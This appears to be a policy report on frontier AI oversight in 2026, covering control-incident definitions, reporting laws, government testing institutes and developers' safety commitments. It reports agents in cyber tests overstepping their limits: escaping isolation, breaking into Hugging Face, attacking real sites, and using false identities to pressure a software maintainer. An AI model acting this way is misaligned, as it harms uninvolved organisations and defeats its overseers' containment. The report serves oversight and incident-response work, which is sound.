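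The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent finds an unguarded route to the internet and a monitor blocks the agent before it does anything significant, that is probably a near-miss. If the agent gets out and attacks a company, that is a control incident even if the attack fails, because the definition does not require harm.

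An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The National Law Review (2026) distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target.

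The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If an attacker has hijacked an agent, the operator needs to block the attacker and filter what the agent reads. If the agent exceeded its task without an attacker's help, the operator needs to examine the agent's training, task and containment. Counting both kinds of incident together would also make models seem less reliable whenever attackers became more active.

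A security executive criticises the exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He argues that NIST's document neglects the organisations that agents attack, for which an intrusion is still an intrusion, whatever caused it. He also notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act on other people's systems.

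The definition can also be hard to apply when one agent influences another. If an agent plants malicious instructions on its own initiative and a second agent obeys them, only the first agent's action is clearly uninstructed. Investigators may need weeks to establish this, so an operator should report the event before classifying it.

Under the practices, an operator that detects an incident should stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the model's weights and logs. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, the operator should test whether its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. If the incident happened during training, the operator must also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.

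### Who has to report what

The May workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) define reporting in the strict sense as formally notifying a designated government body. The main rules differ most in what they count as an incident.

| Rule | What counts | Who receives the report | How soon | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
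| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The same bodies | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act |
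| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
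| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near-misses | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA; the public where appropriate | For the public, as early as feasible | No, although other legal duties still apply |

The laws mainly require reports of serious harm, while the US practices cover the loss of control that might lead to it. SB 53 does cover deception that causes no injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

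Mackenzie Arnold wrote that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seemingly would not be reportable under California's SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's similar law (quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*). That seems right for SB 53, since there was no report of injury or of damage anywhere near a billion dollars. The EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, though officials would have to decide whether it covers a break-in at another company by agents under test.

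A high threshold for reporting incidents spares regulators from sorting through trivial reports. But governments need to learn about failures while they are still harmless, and they have little chance to do so if the law requires reports only after an injury. Requiring confidential reports of significant control incidents, with brief summaries of near-misses, would warn regulators earlier without forcing companies to publish every fault.

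### The incidents of summer 2026

Several organisations discovered in 2026 that agents in their cyber tests had acted against real systems or people. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, which held answers to the test. In a separate test with the security firm Irregular, OpenAI told a model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model then attacked a real website that it had misidentified as part of the exercise, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026).

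Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. It blamed misconfigured test environments. Irregular later traced its customers' cases to a single faulty evaluation scenario, according to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

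The law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt for the developers' tools. That explanation fits the British case poorly, since AISI has no model to sell and had to admit its own failures.

### Which step had missed the danger?

The organisations were already testing for dangerous cyber abilities, but they had paid too little attention to the test itself as a possible source of harm. Their threat scenarios mostly involved a criminal using a released model, but in these incidents an agent caused the trouble while trying to complete a task that its evaluators had set.

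AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. Its main failure was that, by its own account, it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to stay off other people's systems, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. In several runs, an error in the task led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the intended scope. Correcting the error would not have prevented all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

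The safeguards were weaker in the cases involving Irregular. The evaluators relied on isolation that did not exist, and apparently nobody checked it from inside the test environment before the runs. OpenAI's own environment was isolated, but its agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI was relying on containment that would have held only against a less capable hacker, even though the test was meant to measure the model's hacking ability.

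### How quickly the organisations disclosed them

The time from incident to disclosure ranged from days to months:

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An internal OpenAI model got online and posted test results | At least ten weeks before disclosure | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
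| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July |
| AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations | 25–28 July | 4 August |

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives the dates when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, and Cyber Daily gives the date of AISI's disclosure. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack, and Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty Anthropic evaluations went back to April.

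AISI ended the runs within an hour of its first alert and published its account a week later. But the alert came from general security monitoring, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. Anthropic found its cases only by searching old records, and two of the affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing.

Other cases took longer. According to TechRadar, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim notified after four months may have no evidence left to examine.

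A legal deadline would not have prevented most of these delays, because the reporting periods in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code start only when a developer learns of the incident or its model's involvement. If the Philadelphia case had been reportable in California, Anthropic could have taken 72 days to discover it and another 15 to report it without missing the deadline. Regulators who want faster warnings would also have to require monitoring that can detect such events.

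### What changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and a review of how it designs its tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity. It described this as the first phase of a longer effort. It had also begun searching nearly four million messages in past transcripts for similar behaviour, and planned an independent review by METR.

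Anthropic paused the evaluations involved and added safeguards, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI reduced its models' outside connections after the Hugging Face attack but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then used agents to search for weaknesses and found them in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A model in training nevertheless got online in September.

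OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. Agents that need to practise browsing use a stored copy of web material instead of the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI plans to keep models offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not described what safeguards would be good enough. AISI's approach is easier to check because AISI named its conditions before it resumed.

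SC Media suggests that organisations hiring outside evaluators ask whether an evaluator that discovers a fault months later could tell them which runs were affected. Without a record of the affected runs, a developer cannot know which of its earlier results it can still trust.

### How an incident should change the assessment

After an incident, assessors should first add the scenario their assessment missed. There is good evidence that AISI did this. It now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and by late September it had built a test for unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

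The probabilities are harder to revise. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 1 in 12 of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found one case for every 47,000 runs it reviewed. An evaluator planning 1,000 runs should expect about 80 with such actions at AISI's rate and none at Anthropic's. The two rates come from different models and tests, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. An assessor should therefore use the rate from whichever case most resembles its own setup, rather than average the two.

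Even within AISI's test, the rate varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, out of its 43 (21%), and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35 (3%). The usual confidence intervals would be misleading because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI acknowledges that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

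An incident should not usually change how much harm people are willing to tolerate, but it may change the level of capability that would cause that much harm. Suppose police investigating a foiled attack on the water company discover that twenty groups attempt one each year, not ten. A model without safeguards would then hit the regulator's limit at a success rate of about 1.5% in reaching the pumps, down from 2%, so the developer should lower its capability threshold.

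There is much less evidence that the 2026 incidents led to revisions of this kind. The changes AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI announced mostly concern containment, monitoring and test design, and OpenAI kept its existing thresholds for the models it released that autumn.

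## What governments must provide

After the incidents of summer 2026, developers and evaluators mostly chose their own remedies, and few governments could have made them do more. To check a developer's risk assessment and act on the result, a government needs:

- access to models before release, including versions with the safeguards off, while the developer still has time to change its plans;
- legal powers to demand access or information from a company that refuses;
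- expert staff who understand both AI and the harm in question;
- secure facilities, because thieves want unreleased weights, some tests use classified information and agents can escape from a badly isolated network;
- an office that can delay or restrict a model after a bad result.

By late 2026, no government clearly had all five. The UK had access and staff but no powers over developers. The European Union had powers but no routine access before release. The United States had access, but security agencies and White House officials made the main decisions and published little about how they did so.

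### The national bodies compared

| Place | Main body | Founding and renaming | Powers over developers | Access to models | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; renamed February 2025 | None | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Tests of frontier models; free testing software |
| US | CAISSI, part of NIST | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI from autumn 2026 | None | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Testing guidance; evaluations, many of them unpublished |
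| EU | AI Office, part of the Commission | 2024 | The Commission can demand information, test models, restrict them and fine providers | By legal demand | Code of Practice; enforcement of the AI Act |
| Japan | Japan AISI | February 2024 | None | By agreement | Guides to evaluation, red-teaming and incidents |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | None | By agreement | Joint tests; methods for testing whole systems |
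| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | None itself; the science ministry can order corrections | By agreement; the largest models' developers report to the ministry | Evaluation research |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | None | By agreement | Funded research; proposals on openness in testing |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | None | By agreement | Research projects with universities |
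| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | None itself; the internet regulator controls public services | The regulator requires security assessments before many public services launch | Members' research; contact with foreign institutes |

The American institute, CAISI, has much less funding than its British counterpart. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings the American figure to about $15 million for 2026, and puts British funding at almost six times as much. The two comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

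The AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though government salaries rarely compete with those at AI developers. CAISI is much smaller, although Transformer reports that it has some of the best technical people in Washington.

The difference shows in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. This is fair evidence that AISI was more useful to the developers, but the American centre may have found vulnerabilities that the cards don't list, because some of its work is secret.

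Most of the other institutes have no leading frontier developer at home and little influence over those abroad, so they have concentrated on methods. China has leading developers, and its internet regulator can keep a service off the market, but its assessments mostly cover content the government forbids. The power to block a service doesn't guarantee that the regulator has staff who can tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

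### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. India and China are not members. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, made the UK the network's coordinator and confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

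As coordinator, the UK helps shape the members' joint work on measurement, but it cannot give them orders. Membership does not include a right to access models. In September 2026 the United States, a founding member, asked developers to withhold new models from the UK's institute.

The Network's 2024 statement on risk assessment linked test results to limits set in advance, but its publications since it was renamed concern how to run and report tests. A government can learn from these how to measure a model's ability, but they offer little help in deciding how much ability is too much.

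The new name probably reflected this change more than it caused it. The members had already been running joint tests, and the British and American governments had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names earlier in 2025. Governments that disagree about regulation can also share a technical programme more easily. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, one of CAISSI's official tasks is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. CAISSI could hardly do this while helping to write shared limits that other members might turn into law.

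### The UK: testing by agreement

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily give it models before release, and it has no legal power to make them do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

AISI cannot delay a model's release, but its influence inside government partly makes up for this. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. If it found that a model could break into hospital networks, it could warn the developer, ministers and the people who defend those networks.

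The arrangement broke down temporarily in September 2026. Early that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. The company had told AISI that only a set of American organisations could use the model. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

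On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

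The White House reversed its position after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for access, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, since de Zoete had written his letter before the Politico report.

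The American reason had some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it increases the risk of a leak, and a government may want to repair its own systems first. But the British rely on much of the same software. An institute that gets the model last has less time to warn them, and 17 days is more than half of a month-long testing period.

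The White House only made a request, and Anthropic appears to have complied. An agreement between a company and a foreign government therefore also depends on the company's own government, even if that government never issues an order. Narayan seemed to accept this after access returned. He told reporters that a country reliant on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

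A British law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there, so Anthropic could have complied without sending AISI anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. It could do more research on verification and on tracing what agents do, and help private testing firms develop. This would make AISI harder to sideline, but it would not replace testing a dangerous model before criminals can use it.

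### The US: agreements, then a secret benchmark

The American centre also started with voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provided models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

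A month later President Trump gave the leading role to other agencies. He signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It sets up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, consulting other offices, build a classified benchmark of cyber ability. They also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
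2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

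The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Developers can decline to take part, and a covered model carries no extra legal duties. The 30 days of access is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply.

A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled its signing after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks. Thirty days is enough for many automated tests, which can run in parallel, but too short for a study like the eight-week biology trial with novices.

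The designation also depends only on cyber ability. A model that was unusually good at helping people grow a dangerous virus but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the government would have to rely on CAISSI's separate agreements to see it early.

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but did not release the document or its testing metrics, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models,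 top official says*.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called its voluntary nature a "continuing fiction". Both criticisms have some merit, because the order requires nothing of developers but the government can stop a release by other means. By July 2026 it had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. A company that has seen this happen to its rivals may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

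US officials can act on a bad test result, but they don't have to act on test results at all. Transformer describes the decision on Mythos and Fable as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, with little effect on what happened. Without published criteria, a developer cannot tell what evidence would get its model approved.

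### A new name and a weaker centre

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and directs a presidential adviser to draft a federal definition of the new term, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

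The June 2025 renaming mattered more than the second one. The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the centre's name and gave it new priorities, including foreign models and American competitiveness, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISSI's official tasks after the second renaming are almost the same as those from 2025.

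Other events weakened the centre more than either name did. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The halt may not have covered Chinese models at first, since the centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British came out in the summer. The centre has also continued to issue guidance on how to test models, though this doesn't give the public the results for any particular model. One example is NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February.

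In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that the centre will gain prominence and money. Both could happen, because an office close to the president is more likely to be listened to but less able to contradict him.

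A new Super Intelligence Force may settle who is in charge. Trump announced the force on 4 October, and it sits under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to examine the risks and recommend a role for the federal government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

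Congress could write the centre's tasks into law and increase its funding. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do both, raising funding to $20 million, according to Transformer, and a broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a president to close or ignore it, but would not by itself oblige a developer to hand over a model.

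### The EU: powers in law

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office, and can escalate enforcement in several steps.

The EU's AI Office can start by demanding documents from a model's provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

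A provider that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The EU system is the strongest of the three on paper, but it works best once a model is on the market. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, so officials may know about it while it is still in training, but they have no automatic right to test it before release. The Act mostly doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or doesn't offer in Europe, and a recall can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

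Using legal powers well also requires skilled staff. To establish a "serious and substantiated concern", the AI Office needs testers as capable as AISI's and evidence that would hold up if the provider went to court. At the end of 2026 the enforcement powers were only a few months old, so it was not yet clear how the Commission would use them against a company that resisted.

### Which promises have become duties

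Four laws turn parts of the voluntary Seoul commitments into legal duties for developers of the largest models.

| Law | Main duties on frontier developers | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
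| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53 | January 2027 | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks over the model's life, manage incidents and report to the ministry | January 2026; no fines for at least a year, except in serious cases | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

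The penalties vary widely. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue, so the two American laws will influence a large developer mainly through publicity and the fear of lawsuits. The Korean fine is even smaller.

The laws cover publication, assessment and reporting fairly well. None of them directly restates the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. EU law comes closest, because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks and lets the Commission take a model off the market.

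California's SB 53 lets large developers set their own limits but requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework includes a promise to stop, breaking that promise violates the law. The developer may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore avoid a penalty by openly raising its threshold instead of quietly ignoring it. This is still better than a voluntary promise, because outsiders find out about the change.

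Congress could also override both state laws. A draft of the broader federal bill included a provision to do so, but opposition from Democrats all but ended its chances in the current Congress, according to Transformer.

### Should access be voluntary?

Voluntary access has worked better than sceptics might have expected. Governments can sign an agreement in weeks and revise it as the technology changes, while the EU took more than three years to propose and pass the AI Act. Developers also seem more open with testers who cannot punish them. If a tester asks why a model behaves oddly after a long session, an engineer may answer the same day under a voluntary agreement, but the company's lawyers will want to review the answer first if it could support a fine of €600 million.

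The developer decides which models to share, in what form and for how long, so an institute that depends on its goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism. There is no clear evidence that AISI has held back criticism, and it published unflattering results about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026. But outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had, since they see only the reports it publishes.

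Testers can examine a released AI model without the developer's permission, much as a car-safety regulator can buy a car from a dealer and crash it. To test an unreleased model, they need either the developer's consent or a law that gives them access. Consent is least reliable in the case that matters most, when a company suspects that the result will delay a valuable product.

The two approaches could work together. A law could guarantee a technical institute a minimum period to test every model above a threshold with its safeguards off, and leave the rest of the relationship to agreement. A separate office could restrict a model and would have to respond in writing to the institute's findings. South Korea already separates its institute from the ministry that enforces the law. In the EU, the AI Office both tests models and helps to enforce the rules, so anything a company tells its testers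 it also tells its regulator. Separating the two roles would slow the process somewhat, and the institute would have to pass on serious dangers whatever it had promised the developer. Even so, developers would be more candid with the institute than with a single body that did both jobs.

Governments can also use their purchasing power to get AI systems evaluated. According to NIST, the American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations when the government chooses AI systems. A company that wants the contract has to accept the evaluation, but this gives the government no leverage over companies that don't need its business.

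### Can the public trust a secret test?

Test questions are worth keeping secret because published ones can end up in training data, and because attackers could use a public test of hacking ability as a list of useful targets. A classified benchmark can also draw on what intelligence agencies know about real attackers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified process but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has both the access and the expertise to catch its mistakes. Outsiders know about the faulty router setting in AISI's Zero Energy test because AISI described the test, but they would never learn of a similar error in the NSA's benchmark.

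The criteria for trusted partners are missing too. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the government could use the selection of partners against companies it is in conflict with. The risk is plausible, since the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company was suing to overturn the label.

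The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on government contracts, often from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they could catch technical mistakes but are less likely to resist political pressure.

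A government can also keep a test's questions secret and publish almost everything else. CAISSI did this with DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with the company Scale AI. Model developers can't see the 600 questions, but the subjects covered are public, as is the top score among about 30 models, roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of task in its benchmark, the uncertainty of its scores and the number of models it has designated, without helping an attacker.

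## Checking whether developers keep their commitments

No regulator enforces the Seoul commitments, but the companies made them publicly, so anyone can compare them with what the companies have since published.

### Six questions and the documents that answer them

An assessor can reduce the commitments to six questions, each of which a particular kind of document would settle.

| Question | Source of the promise | What would prove it |
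|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published a safety framework? | Central promise | The framework itself, with a date and version number |
| Can others tell whether a model has crossed each threshold? | Clause II | Definitions of the thresholds, and a test report with scores, a baseline and the score that counts as crossing |
| Does each threshold have a stated response? | Clauses III and IV | A list of the safeguards required, and the conditions for stopping |
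| Did outsiders have a say? | Clauses II and VIII | The outsiders' own report, with the terms of their access |
| Did the developer run its tests on time? | Clause I | Dated test records, compared with release dates |
| Did it disclose its results and any changes to the framework? | Clause VII and the opening text | A report for each model, and every old version of the framework with reasons for the changes |

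An assessor needs only four marks for each commitment: met, partly met, not met and not shown. "Not shown" is for missing evidence, since a company may have run a test properly without sharing the record. An assessor who relies on a company's statement about its own conduct should say so, because it is weaker evidence than a document from someone else.

The marks should not be added up, because a developer that had done everything except test its model would get a misleading five out of six.

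The assessor should also judge whether a company kept its promise separately from whether its practice is good. For example, a company that openly states it consults no outsiders has kept its promise under clause VIII, but the assessor can still criticise it for not consulting any.

Some developers have more than one framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate document to meet their legal obligations, while Google DeepMind has not. If a company has two documents, the assessor needs to find out which one it uses to decide whether to release a model.

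### Google DeepMind and Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a good test case because it is fairly detailed and Google has recently applied it to a powerful model. The main thresholds in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google added no protections. Some of these have Tracked Capability Levels below them, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly before the critical levels, to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment.

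On 30 September 2026, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon and began giving it to selected cybersecurity defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), followed in October. A reasonable assessor might give these marks:

| Question | Mark | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Met | Nothing |
| Thresholds measurable | Partly met | A number or a worked example for "severe" and "significant" harm |
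| Response stated | Partly met | A rule on when to stop developing a model |
| Outsiders involved | Partly met | An account of who advised on the thresholds |
| Tests on time | Not shown | Test dates before 30 September, or a recorded decision that the early release was low-risk |
| Results and changes disclosed | Partly met | Reasons for each change, and results that outsiders can interpret |

It is easy to check whether a developer has published a safety framework. Google released version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments, and version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, just before the Paris deadline.

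The thresholds are harder to check. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". One strength is that Google specifies the baseline, a world without generative AI. But the framework gives no figure for how much uplift is sufficient or how much harm is severe, so an assessor can't tell exactly where the threshold is. The GovAI critique points out that the critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in the words "severe" and "significant", which Google does not explain in practical terms.

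The framework also has a more precise threshold. A model reaches the highest level for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Outsiders would need access to Google to check this, but they would at least know what to look for.

Google's framework is mostly clear about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. At a critical level, Google must write a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before external release. The framework does not name that body, so outsiders cannot tell who could block a release.

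The framework also lets Google protect a model's weights below the recommended security level if the protection matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release. It also has no explicit rule for halting development, despite clause IV.

The Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. These are good evidence that outsiders tested the model, but not that they helped to set the thresholds, which clause II also covers. The framework provides for outside experts "as needed", and the GovAI critique objects that Google doesn't specify when that is, what the experts would do or what information they would get. The critique contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of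 its risk reports under certain conditions.

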